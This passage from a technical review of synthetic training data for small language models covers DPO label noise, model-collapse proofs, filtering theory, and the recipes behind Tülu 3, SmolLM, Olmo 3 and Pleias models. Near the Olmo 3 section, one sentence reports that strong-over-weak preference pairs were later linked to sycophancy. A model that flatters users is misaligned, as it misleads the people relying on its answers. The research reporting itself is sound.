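Suppose *p* is 0.2, so the student gives the label a low probability. At *w* = 1, as in ordinary DPO, the loss is 1.61, which pushes the student hard towards the label. At *w* = 0.5, the probability is 0.5 whatever the value of *p*, so the student learns nothing from the pair. At *w* = 0, training treats the label as reversed, and the loss is 0.22. A penalty on low weights keeps *w* at 1 for most pairs.

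It isn't clear that the method works by finding the errors. It flagged only 30–31% of the reversed labels, along with 11–13% of the others. PLC-DPO, an earlier method that also adjusts the loss for each pair, spread its corrections almost evenly over right and wrong labels and did just as well. Both also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been reversed. Some of the benefit may come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback, or from a more general effect on training.

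Random reversals are also more damaging than some real errors, because they affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. GPT-4o disagreed with the size rule on about a fifth of the Qwen 2.5 pairs, but when Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead, the student's average fell only from 63.4 to 62.9. Many of the disputed pairs were probably close calls, where a wrong label does less damage.

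## What the mathematical results say

Proofs avoid the chance variation that makes experiments hard to compare, but they require replacing the language model with something simple enough to analyse. Most of the proofs here concern models that fit a straight line or draw a single boundary between two classes. How useful these proofs are to a developer depends on how closely that setting resembles one round of fine-tuning a small model.

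### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. In the simplest case, the starting distribution is normal, and each model is a normal distribution with the mean and variance of 100 numbers drawn from the one before it.

The spread of a sample around its own mean is, on average, slightly smaller than the spread of the distribution it came from. With *n* numbers per round, the average variance after *k* rounds is

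$$E[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

For *n* = 100, one round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A few runs with unusually high variance raise that average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%. The usual correction, dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance, keeps the average constant, but the median run still falls to about 36%.

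Rare values disappear first. In the original distribution, 4.6% of draws lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. When 37% of the variance is left and the mean is unchanged, only 0.1% lie beyond those same points. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes generative models that likewise lose rare cases early and end up with a narrow range of outputs. In instruction data, the rare cases would be unusual requests and uncommon ways of answering them.

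All of these results assume that each round's data replaces the previous round's. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable under that assumption, whatever the model's capacity.

One round of fine-tuning differs greatly from this setting. The teacher is usually a different and larger model, the student has already learned from human text in pretraining, and the process stops after one round, when the example above has lost 1% of its variance. Self-rewarding training is closer because the model repeatedly trains on its own answers, but Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds.

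### Adding synthetic data to real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the old data stays. Their proof is for linear regression. There are *T* real examples, each with *d* independent, normally distributed inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². A model estimates the weights and relabels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next model. Earlier work had shown that the error after *n* rounds of replacement is

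$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

If each round's data instead joins everything before it, the error is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times \frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The data from round *i* makes up 1/*i* of the total when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum of these terms is finite. The table gives the error as a multiple of the error with real data alone. Its middle column covers a variant in which the dataset grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output.

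| Rounds | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Volume alone slows the damage, but only keeping the real data puts a limit on it.

Even so, the error in the last column never falls, because a model's unfiltered output contains no new information about the true weights. Ten times as many real examples would cut the error to less than a tenth of its value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulation can leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

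Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained tiny language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output raised the test loss with each round, while adding the output to the existing data kept the loss level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic. Keeping a good fixed source seems to have mattered, regardless of who wrote it.

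*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors grow exponentially over repeated rounds unless there is enough real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This proof is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay within a limit and still stop falling.

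Proofs about endless rounds also have limited practical use. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) notes that real training runs have a finite number of rounds and a fixed budget of real data. A fine-tuning set may contain no human-written answers, so a developer's nearest equivalent of accumulation is to keep earlier examples when adding new ones, as Kessler and colleagues did in their loop. The theorem suggests that this is safer than starting over each round, but it gives no reason to expect the added data to help.

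### Imperfect filters

Filtering can add information that a teacher's raw output lacks. Suppose a teacher writes 1,000 answers and half are right. A filter that passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 450 right and 100 wrong, so the share of right answers rises from 50% to about 82%, even though neither the teacher nor the filter is reliable. To improve the data, the filter only has to pass right answers more often than wrong ones, which is easier than writing right answers.

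Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, proved how bad the teacher can be before training fails. In their setting a linear classifier learns to assign one of two labels. If the filter passes right labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ, training succeeds as long as the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

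For the filter above, *p*<sub>⋆</sub> is 1/(1 + 0.2/0.9), or about 82%. This is the largest share of wrong answers before filtering at which training still works. The 82% in the earlier example was the share of right answers after filtering, and the two figures match only because half the answers in that example were right. At the limit *p*<sub>⋆</sub>, equal numbers of right and wrong labels pass the filter. The student reaches 100% accuracy below the limit and 0% above it, where it learns the opposite of the truth. Without a filter, the limit is 50%.

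Such a sharp switch requires unlimited data, two possible labels, and a filter that treats each example independently. A chat model doesn't take a majority vote between two labels, and training it on data with 18% wrong answers may well teach it some wrong facts. Average pass rates can also hide errors that the teacher and judge share. If the teacher generates the claim that paneer keeps without a refrigerator and the judge always scores it as correct, the filter passes every one of those errors, however well it works on other topics.

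The experiments in the same paper are closer to practice. A small transformer trained to calculate eigenvalues was right 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was right for 60% of problems, but the candidate it assigned the highest probability was right for only 19%. Training a new model on 10 million of its unfiltered answers gave worse results than the original, while filtering the answers perfectly nearly doubled the accuracy.

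Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on news summaries and used it to generate more. Filtering these with a Llama 3 model that wrote better summaries worked about as well as random selection, but keeping the summaries that were most predictable to Llama 2 produced a student better than the original model, so a stronger model is not always a better filter. In a simulation with a weak filter, training on about 10,000 examples worked better than training on more, which suggests that more data can hurt when the filter lets too many errors through.

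Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the earlier proof assumes a very particular kind of error, random noise on the labels. Their own analysis uses linear regression and a filter whose weights differ from the true ones. The filter accepts an example if its output is close enough to what the filter's weights predict. Filtering reduces the random error in the student's estimate but biases it towards the filter's weights. One round therefore helps if those weights are close to the true ones and enough examples pass. Over many rounds, with a growing number of examples, the student converges on the filter's weights instead of the true ones.

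They saw a similar pattern when they retrained an image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits, using a filter trained on 60,000. Quality improved quickly for about 15 rounds, then levelled off below that of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker filters, quality levelled off sooner and sometimes declined.

The one-round result is the most relevant to most fine-tuning, and it is encouraging, but it assumes that the judge's bias is small. That may not be true of an LLM judge that favours long or heavily formatted answers. Repeated rounds with the same judge would probably move the student further towards the kind of answers that judge favours.

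### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, where a model sorts inputs into two classes using a list of *d* weights, which can be pictured as an arrow. If the inputs are normally distributed, accuracy depends only on the angle between the model's arrow and the true one. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° off, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off.

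The proof has four steps:

1. Both teachers label each input. The better teacher's label is the chosen one and the worse teacher's is the rejected one, even when the chosen label is wrong.
2. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected one. Where the teachers agree, these changes cancel.
3. Averaged over all inputs, the remaining push points along the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.
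4. The better teacher's arrow has a larger component in the true direction (0.588 against 0.309), so the difference has a positive component there, 0.279.

The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which point in other directions. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

where the α terms are the components of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student in the true direction, and the *e* terms are what is left of each arrow. The first part is the useful signal, here 0.096. The second part does harm when the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own. In high dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so this part is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 weights, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve this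 student.

The guaranteed improvement may be small. If all three models' errors are unrelated, this student can improve from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for too long would eventually lower it to about 57%, below both teachers, because the accumulated updates would overwhelm what it had already learned. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, they mostly cancel, and the best possible result is about 87%. By this reasoning, a good pair of teachers differs in skill but is otherwise similar.

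A single round of preference training matches parts of this setting. The student is already competent, has far more than 2,000 parameters, and its parameters change only slightly. But the proof uses a simpler loss than DPO, with no reference model, and assumes the teachers' errors are random. Real models learn from overlapping data and share habits such as writing at length. If the student is already wordy and the better teacher is wordier than the worse one, training can make the student even wordier. In the proof, the gain also grows with the gap between teachers, but in the experiments it levelled off.

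### Why the chosen response matters in DPO

Pan and colleagues analysed DPO itself. For a given prompt, let π<sub>*w*</sub> be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and π<sub>*l*</sub> the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

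A response gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Replacing one kind of rejected response with another, such as refusals with gibberish, may make little difference if both kinds almost never appear among the chosen responses.

When β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, the formula reduces to π<sub>*w*</sub>, so the student copies the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this to suggest that the quality of the chosen responses limits the student. However, they note that β is commonly between 0.03 and 0.1, and the formula behaves differently in that range.

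| Chosen responses right | Rejected responses right | Student before | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 99% |

At β = 0.1, the ideal student is far better than the chosen responses, even in the last row, where those responses are worse than the student was before training. The formula is therefore compatible with delta learning and doesn't by itself limit the student to the quality of the chosen responses. Real training stops well short of this optimum, which would require unlimited data and a model able to represent any distribution.

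They also argue that DPO can't raise the probability of an excellent response that never appears in the preference pairs. This treats each response's score as separate from the others, but responses in a language model share parameters, so training on one changes the scores of many. The bold-heading experiment is a clear counterexample to their claim.

The strongest support for chosen quality comes from a special case in which the chosen responses are fixed and the student writes new rejected ones throughout training. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half. The average push from the rejected responses is then zero, because a model's probabilities must sum to one and its own samples pull equally in all directions. What remains is approximately

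$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla \left( \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

This is SFT on the chosen responses with a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is consistent with the experiment in which the two methods scored nearly the same.

Most preference training of small models uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models, so the rejected responses don't cancel in this way. They come closest to cancelling at the start of training, if the student wrote the rejected responses itself. The general formula's independence assumption fits pairs labelled by model size, because each model answers separately. It fits UltraFeedback less well, because a judge picks the chosen and rejected responses from the same four answers.

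## What the builders of released small models report

A published recipe describes a combination of data, teachers and training settings that produced a working model. The builders usually changed many things at once, so the final scores seldom show which change mattered. Ablations, in which the builders remove or swap one component and train again, give better evidence.

Four releases have enough documentation to compare. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describe models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. *SmolLM2* (2025) and Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describe two smaller models.

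| | Tülu 3 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 939,000 examples | 1.1 million examples | 1.8 billion tokens | 2.15 million examples |
| Main teachers for new data | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-4.1 and others |
| Preference pairs | 271,000, ranked by GPT-4o | UltraFeedback | Tülu 3's pairs, plus Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 260,000, from Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B and from a GPT judge |
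| Order of stages | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | SFT, DPO | Reasoning training, SFT, a variant of DPO, merging | Reasoning SFT, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |

The reinforcement learning stages reward answers that pass a program's checks in maths, code and tasks with explicit constraints.

### Tülu 3 8B

Lambert and colleagues began by listing the skills in which Llama 3.1, trained on their previous dataset, lagged behind other models. They built a separate data mixture for each skill to see how high a model could score on it, then combined the mixtures and adjusted the result. Maths makes up 36% of the final instruction data, code 15%, safety 12% and real conversations from WildChat 11%. Persona prompts produced about 30% of the examples. The team kept existing answers by people or leading models and had GPT-4o write most of the rest.

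They also removed training prompts that overlapped with test questions. They counted a prompt as overlapping if the eight-token sequences it shared with a test question covered more than half of the question's tokens. This removed 11% of one maths dataset.

The ablations each removed one part of the instruction data before SFT. The average covers 12 scores.

| Data removed | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | GSM8K | Safety |
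|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 12.4 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 7.5 | 70.1 | 75.8 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 58.0 | 12.4 | 71.0 | 76.9 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 58.6 | 13.5 | 53.6 | 76.8 | 93.9 |
| Maths data | 58.2 | 12.0 | 70.6 | 64.1 | 93.5 |

Five runs on the full data with different random seeds had average scores between 59.8 and 60.1, so chance is unlikely to explain these drops. Each removal also made the dataset smaller, but having less data overall would not explain why the largest loss was always in the skill the removed data targeted. Removing WildChat had the broadest effect, lowering ten of the twelve scores, nine of them by less than 3 points.

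The persona result shows that the number of examples can be a poor measure of their value. Removing the persona data took out about 220,000 maths examples, yet the GSM8K score rose slightly and the score on the harder MATH test fell by only 1.4 points. The remaining 114,000 maths examples were evidently almost enough to maintain performance. The change also removed 30,000 examples with explicit constraints, about 3% of the mixture, and the IFEval score fell by 19.2 points. GPT-4o had written those examples to cover the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so some of the gain from including them may be specific to that test.

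DPO then raised the average from 60.6 to 64.7, and reinforcement learning raised it to 65.1. (The SFT average differs slightly from the one in the ablations.) The AlpacaEval 2 score improved most during DPO, from 12.4 to 33.5, while the safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2.

In one experiment on the preference data, the team added constraints to existing prompts and used a program to check whether the chosen answers met them. Only about 26,000 of more than 66,000 did. Adding the verified pairs raised the IFEval score by just 1 point and slightly lowered the average score, so the team used the unverified version in the final mixture.

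For the other set, GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint, and an answer to the relaxed prompt became the rejected response to the original. These 20,000 pairs raised IFEval scores significantly with little harm to the average score. A clear, relevant fault in the rejected response seems to have helped more than a guarantee that the chosen response was correct.

The choice of judge hardly mattered. When five models, from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o, ranked responses to the same 10,000 prompts, the resulting students averaged between 56.6 and 57.3.

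### SmolLM2 and SmolTalk

SmolLM2's base model was better than others of its size on several tests, but after fine-tuning on public instruction datasets it performed worse than those models' chat versions. Hugging Face therefore built SmolTalk, which mixes existing datasets with new ones.

The largest part, 431,000 conversations, comes from Magpie-Ultra. Llama 3.1 405B generated a million three-turn conversations with the Magpie method, using system messages to balance the topics. Smaller Llama models checked quality and safety, a reward model scored the conversations, and an embedding model found near-duplicates.

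A smaller set, Smol-Constraint, trains the model to follow explicit constraints. Qwen2.5 72B generated 550,000 instructions, and filtering out contradictory constraints and wrong answers left 56,300. Removing examples that shared a ten-word sequence with IFEval left about 36,000. More than a third of the otherwise acceptable examples overlapped with the test, so a teacher asked for IFEval-style prompts can easily reproduce parts of IFEval.

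The team fine-tuned the same base model on different datasets. All but the last row used one pass over the data.

| Training data | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 30.0 | 1.02 | 42.9 |
| Magpie-Pro, multi-turn | 31.7 | 5.40 | 20.6 |
| Magpie-Ultra | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 |
| Magpie-Ultra with constraints, rewriting and summaries | 48.2 | 5.28 | 19.9 |
| The same, with 20% NuminaMath | 46.3 | 5.99 | 25.3 |
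| The same, with 20% MetaMathQA | 45.0 | 5.02 | 47.1 |
| SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 |
| SmolTalk, two passes | 57.1 | 6.11 | 47.5 |

The comparison between the two maths datasets is the fairest because each filled the same share of the mixture. Training on MetaMathQA gave almost twice the GSM8K score of training on NuminaMath, but NuminaMath gave better results on MT-Bench and slightly better results on MATH. SmolTalk includes both datasets. Neither is better in general, so a single quality ranking would have been misleading.

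OpenHermes's MT-Bench score of 1.02 is close to the lowest possible. A formatting or evaluation fault seems a more likely cause than bad data, especially since the same model did well on GSM8K.

For DPO, the team tried several public datasets and found UltraFeedback the most consistently useful. The gains were small. MT-Bench rose from 6.11 to 6.13 and MATH from 19.6 to 21.0, while IFEval fell from 57.1 to 56.7. The high β of 0.5 may be one reason, since it kept the student close to its reference model.

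Hugging Face fine-tuned the 135M and 360M versions of SmolLM2 on an easier version of SmolTalk, removing function calling and the hardest Magpie-Ultra examples to suit the models' capacity. This fits the evidence that small student models can struggle with difficult data, but *SmolLM2* reports no comparison with the full SmolTalk at those sizes.

### When training settings look like data effects

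The last two rows of the SmolTalk table show results for one and two training passes over the same data. The second pass raised the IFEval score by 10.4 points, nearly as much as the three task-specific datasets had added. Anyone comparing the two-pass model with a one-pass model trained on another dataset could easily attribute that gain to the data.

Alrashed (2024) gives a more direct warning in *SmolTulu*. He trained the SmolLM2 1.7B base model on Tülu 3's data with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is the number of examples that contribute to an update. During SFT, one run used a learning rate of 9 × 10<sup>−5</sup> with batches of 8, and the other used 3.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> with batches of 32. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was about 116 times as high in the first run, which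 also had the higher ratio during DPO. The table shows scores after DPO.

| Test | Tülu 3 data, high ratio | Tülu 3 data, low ratio | SmolLM2 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 67.7 | 56.6 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | 51.6 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| ARC (science questions) | 51.5 | 57.1 | 51.7 |

With the high ratio, Tülu 3's data looks 11 points better than SmolLM2's data on IFEval and also better on GSM8K. With the low ratio, it looks no better on IFEval, worse on GSM8K and better on ARC. Each column reports a single run, so some of the difference may be chance, but changing the seed changed Tülu 3 8B's average by only 0.3 points.

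Settings chosen on a tiny model may not carry over to a larger one. In Alrashed's tests with the 135M model, IFEval scores were highest at low ratios of learning rate to batch size, the opposite of the result at 1.7B. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* also reports that OLMo 2 needed much higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

Tülu 3's tests show the same problem in preference training. An early SFT model averaged 55.7. One pass over UltraFeedback with a length-normalised form of DPO raised the average to 57.3, while three passes with the same learning rate and β lowered it to 53.4, so the same pairs could appear helpful or harmful depending on the number of passes. The average after SFT also varied from 51.6 to 53.0 depending on the chat template, a slightly larger difference than removing WildChat made.

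The base model can matter more than any of these data choices. After SFT on the same Tülu 3 data, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. Final scores from two releases with different base models are therefore very weak evidence of whose instruction data is better.

### SmolLM3 and its reasoning mode

SmolLM3 answers directly or reasons at length first, depending on a flag in the system message. Before SFT, Hugging Face trained it for four passes on 35 billion tokens of reasoning text, from OpenThoughts 3 and an NVIDIA dataset with answers by DeepSeek-R1. The SFT data has 1 billion tokens of direct answers and 0.8 billion with reasoning. Few public datasets had reasoning for everyday or multi-turn chat, so Hugging Face filled the gaps by having Qwen3 32B answer existing prompts in reasoning mode.

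The preference pairs for direct answers came from Tülu 3. For the reasoning mode, the chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Training used Anchored Preference Optimization, a variant of DPO that the team found more stable.

Reasoning training made SmolLM3 worse at handling very long inputs. Hugging Face repaired this by taking a weighted average of parameters, with 0.9 on the preference-trained models and 0.1 on an earlier checkpoint that handled long inputs well. The final model scored 36.7% on the competition maths test AIME 2025 with reasoning and 9.3% without, but Hugging Face did not publish results that separate the effect of the preference pairs from that of the rest of the training.

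### Olmo 3 7B

Olmo 3 uses the same strong-over-weak pairing, and its builders did test it. They trained two versions of the 7B model on such pairs: Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which doesn't. The UltraFeedback method would have been harder to use for Think because it needs responses from many models, and few open models reveal their reasoning.

Think's instruction data has 2.27 million examples. QwQ 32B generated most of the maths and code answers, and DeepSeek-R1 generated the chat and safety ones. Programs ran code against tests and checked whether responses met explicit constraints. Other filters removed unfinished or repetitive reasoning, mentions of other developers' models, and text that contained many Chinese characters or expressed Chinese political values. In the preference data, Ettinger and colleagues filtered only the chosen responses, on the theory that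 a faulty rejected response could still provide a useful contrast.

The main test started from a development version of Think after SFT. The averages cover ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of chosen responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| Further SFT on the chosen responses | 64.5 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

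This agrees with delta learning, but it fits less well with the earlier pattern, in which SFT hurt only when the chosen responses were worse than the student's. Training on Qwen3 32B's responses hurt the student even though Qwen3 32B scored 13 points higher. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its responses were weaker than the data the student had already seen. Another possibility is that its reasoning style conflicted with the one the student had learned from QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1.

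For Instruct, the team compared several sources of preference pairs on nine benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average | BigBench Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 | 84.5 |
| Newer responses and judge | 55.4 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response as rejected | 57.4 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 82.3 |
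| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 78.6 |
| Both of the last two sources | 60.4 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 83.0 |

Better response writers and a better judge brought no overall gain, probably because nearly all the responses were now good, which left little contrast within each pair. The AlpacaEval 2 score still rose by 12.3 points, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have stopped at the third row. Making the rejected responses worse restored the overall gain.

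Combining the two sources worked best, but one benchmark, BigBench Hard, accounts for about 70% of the improvement over using the Qwen3 pairs alone. Scores on the other eight benchmarks rose by about 1 point on average.

The size difference also created a length difference. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and the gap was almost as large in the judged pairs. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. This lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the model wrote shorter answers and did better after reinforcement learning. A length filter doesn't remove every unwanted habit, and Blank and colleagues later linked the same pairing to sycophancy.

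Olmo 3's instruction-data experiments are harder to interpret because most of them added up to 100,000 examples of one type to a base mixture of 100,000, changing both the type and the amount of data. In the experiments for the Instruct model, adding WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2, in line with Tülu 3's result. Adding constraint data raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but lowered a coding test score from 23.2 to 14.6.

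The Think version also included swaps, one of which replaced the mixture's code examples with NVIDIA's and lowered the average from 39.2 to 34.5. The final dataset still includes about 114,000 NVIDIA examples because, the team reasoned, almost every dataset had helped on at least one evaluation. With nine evaluations, a dataset with no effect would very probably seem to help on at least one by chance.

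Training Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint instead of the base model raised its average score from 44.5 to 47.8. Its answers stayed short and showed no traces of the reasoning style.

### How much data the recipes call for

The four recipes are more alike in method than in dataset size. All four teams combined public datasets, had much larger models write new answers, and added data for skills where their own model was weak. None trained a general assistant on only a few thousand examples.

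Lambert and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of instruction data by training on smaller samples of the Tülu 3 mixture with the same proportions. The average score kept rising up to the full 939,000 examples, with large gains on GSM8K, although scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell. They stopped there because they had set aside the remaining prompts for preference training. The result is consistent with the finding that a small random subset can provide most of the benefit, since later examples can still add smaller gains.

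The two Allen Institute recipes differ on how much preference data helps. Tülu 3 improved as the number of pairs with unique prompts grew, and its final mixture has 271,000 pairs. Extra pairs for the same prompts did not help. With UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts, 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000. Olmo 3's scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test peaked at about 75,000 to 100,000 Qwen3 pairs, and its AIME 2024 score was still improving when those two began to fall.

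More pairs also mean more training steps, so the decline may come from too much optimisation rather than from bad additional data. Ettinger and colleagues therefore tuned the number of pairs together with the learning rate.

The reports disagree most sharply about reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 1,000 questions chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with written-out reasoning. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, a difference of two questions out of 30. A later version, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

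*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH after training a 32B model on 817 examples. It argues that a few examples suffice if pretraining has supplied the knowledge and the examples demonstrate good reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly interprets the s1 result as evidence that the ability was already latent in the model.

By contrast, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that a 7B model kept improving as its reasoning data grew to 1.2 million examples. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, that model scored 67.7% on AIME 2024, higher than both 32B models' scores. The comparison is rough because the teachers and test procedures differed, but it shows that a small model can benefit from far more than a thousand examples.

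A smaller model may need more examples because it has less relevant knowledge, which would fit LIMO's first condition. Training models of several sizes on the same sets would test this. Much of the volume in OpenThoughts 3 also comes from repeating each maths question 16 times with different solutions. Repeated prompts apparently helped here, unlike in Tülu 3's preference data, perhaps because each new solution shows another way to reason.

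However, training on a million reasoning examples did not make the OpenThoughts model a good general assistant. It scored 51.7 on IFEval and 24.0 on AlpacaEval 2, while Olmo 3 Think scored 77.9 and 43.9 after SFT. Olmo's SFT data included most of the same maths problems, along with chat and constraint data.

### Synthetic data from the start

*It's All Training* (2026) describes models from the French company Pleias that have no separate SFT or preference stage, because they train from the beginning on SYNTH. This corpus of almost 80 billion tokens consists of questions, reasoning and answers. The dense models have 56 million to about 600 million parameters. A larger model has 13 billion but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

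The source material is a fixed set of 58,698 articles, mostly from Wikipedia, and the main pipeline works as follows:

1. A leading large model writes examples, which the team uses to fine-tune two smaller generators, one for questions and one for reasoning and answers.
2. The first generator writes about 100 questions for each passage. Randomly drawn settings vary features such as difficulty, language and type of user.
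3. A search tool finds a related passage to go with the original.
4. The second generator writes the reasoning and the answer from both passages.

In 20% of the examples, the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Without these examples, the model would learn to answer every question confidently.

The 600M model came within 4.7 points of Qwen3 0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after training on a small fraction of Qwen3's token count. The 600M model's count excludes the text used to train the models that generated SYNTH, so the saving applies only to training the student.

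To isolate the effect of the data, the team trained two more 600M models of the same design, one on Wikipedia text and one on educational PDFs. Neither could answer in the required format, so the team also fine-tuned both on about 100,000 SmolTalk conversations and 40,000 exam questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11–14 on open-ended ones. This is good evidence that SYNTH suits very small models better than either of those corpora followed by brief SFT. It is weaker evidence that SYNTH beats a full conventional recipe like SmolLM2's, which used 11 trillion tokens of varied text and then all of SmolTalk.

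A second ablation removed the reasoning from SYNTH but kept the questions and answers, with the same number of training tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, from 42.2% to 41.8%, while open-ended accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The largest losses were about 9 points on TruthfulQA and 10 on questions about nuclear engineering. Factual recall stayed almost the same, so at this size the written reasoning seems to have helped the model use what it knew more than remember facts.

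## What inspection of public datasets has found

Without training a model on a dataset, developers can count its topics, find duplicates and broken records, look for stored scores that contradict each other, and trace which models wrote the answers. But inspection can't show how much a fault matters to a student model, because that depends on the student and on the rest of the data. The most informative studies therefore inspect the data first and then train a model on the records they keep.

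### Tülu 3 and SmolTalk compared

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used Llama 3.3 70B to label nearly two million examples from the Tülu 3 and SmolTalk instruction datasets. The model labelled each example's task type, difficulty and language, and rated the clarity of the prompt from "very poor" to "excellent".

Responses received a separate score. For single-turn examples, this score was Magpie's measure of how much higher a reward model scored the stored response than a response from a reference model. For longer conversations, Llama rated the whole exchange from 0 to 5.

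| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | 911,782 | 1,024,791 |
| More than one turn | 4.5% | 70% |
| Maths | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | About 10% | About 30% |
| Prompts rated good or excellent | 83% | Over 85% |

Labelling each example by topic gives different proportions from counting source files. SmolTalk's two maths collections make up about 14% of its examples, but 23% of its examples are about maths, because its general conversations include many maths questions.

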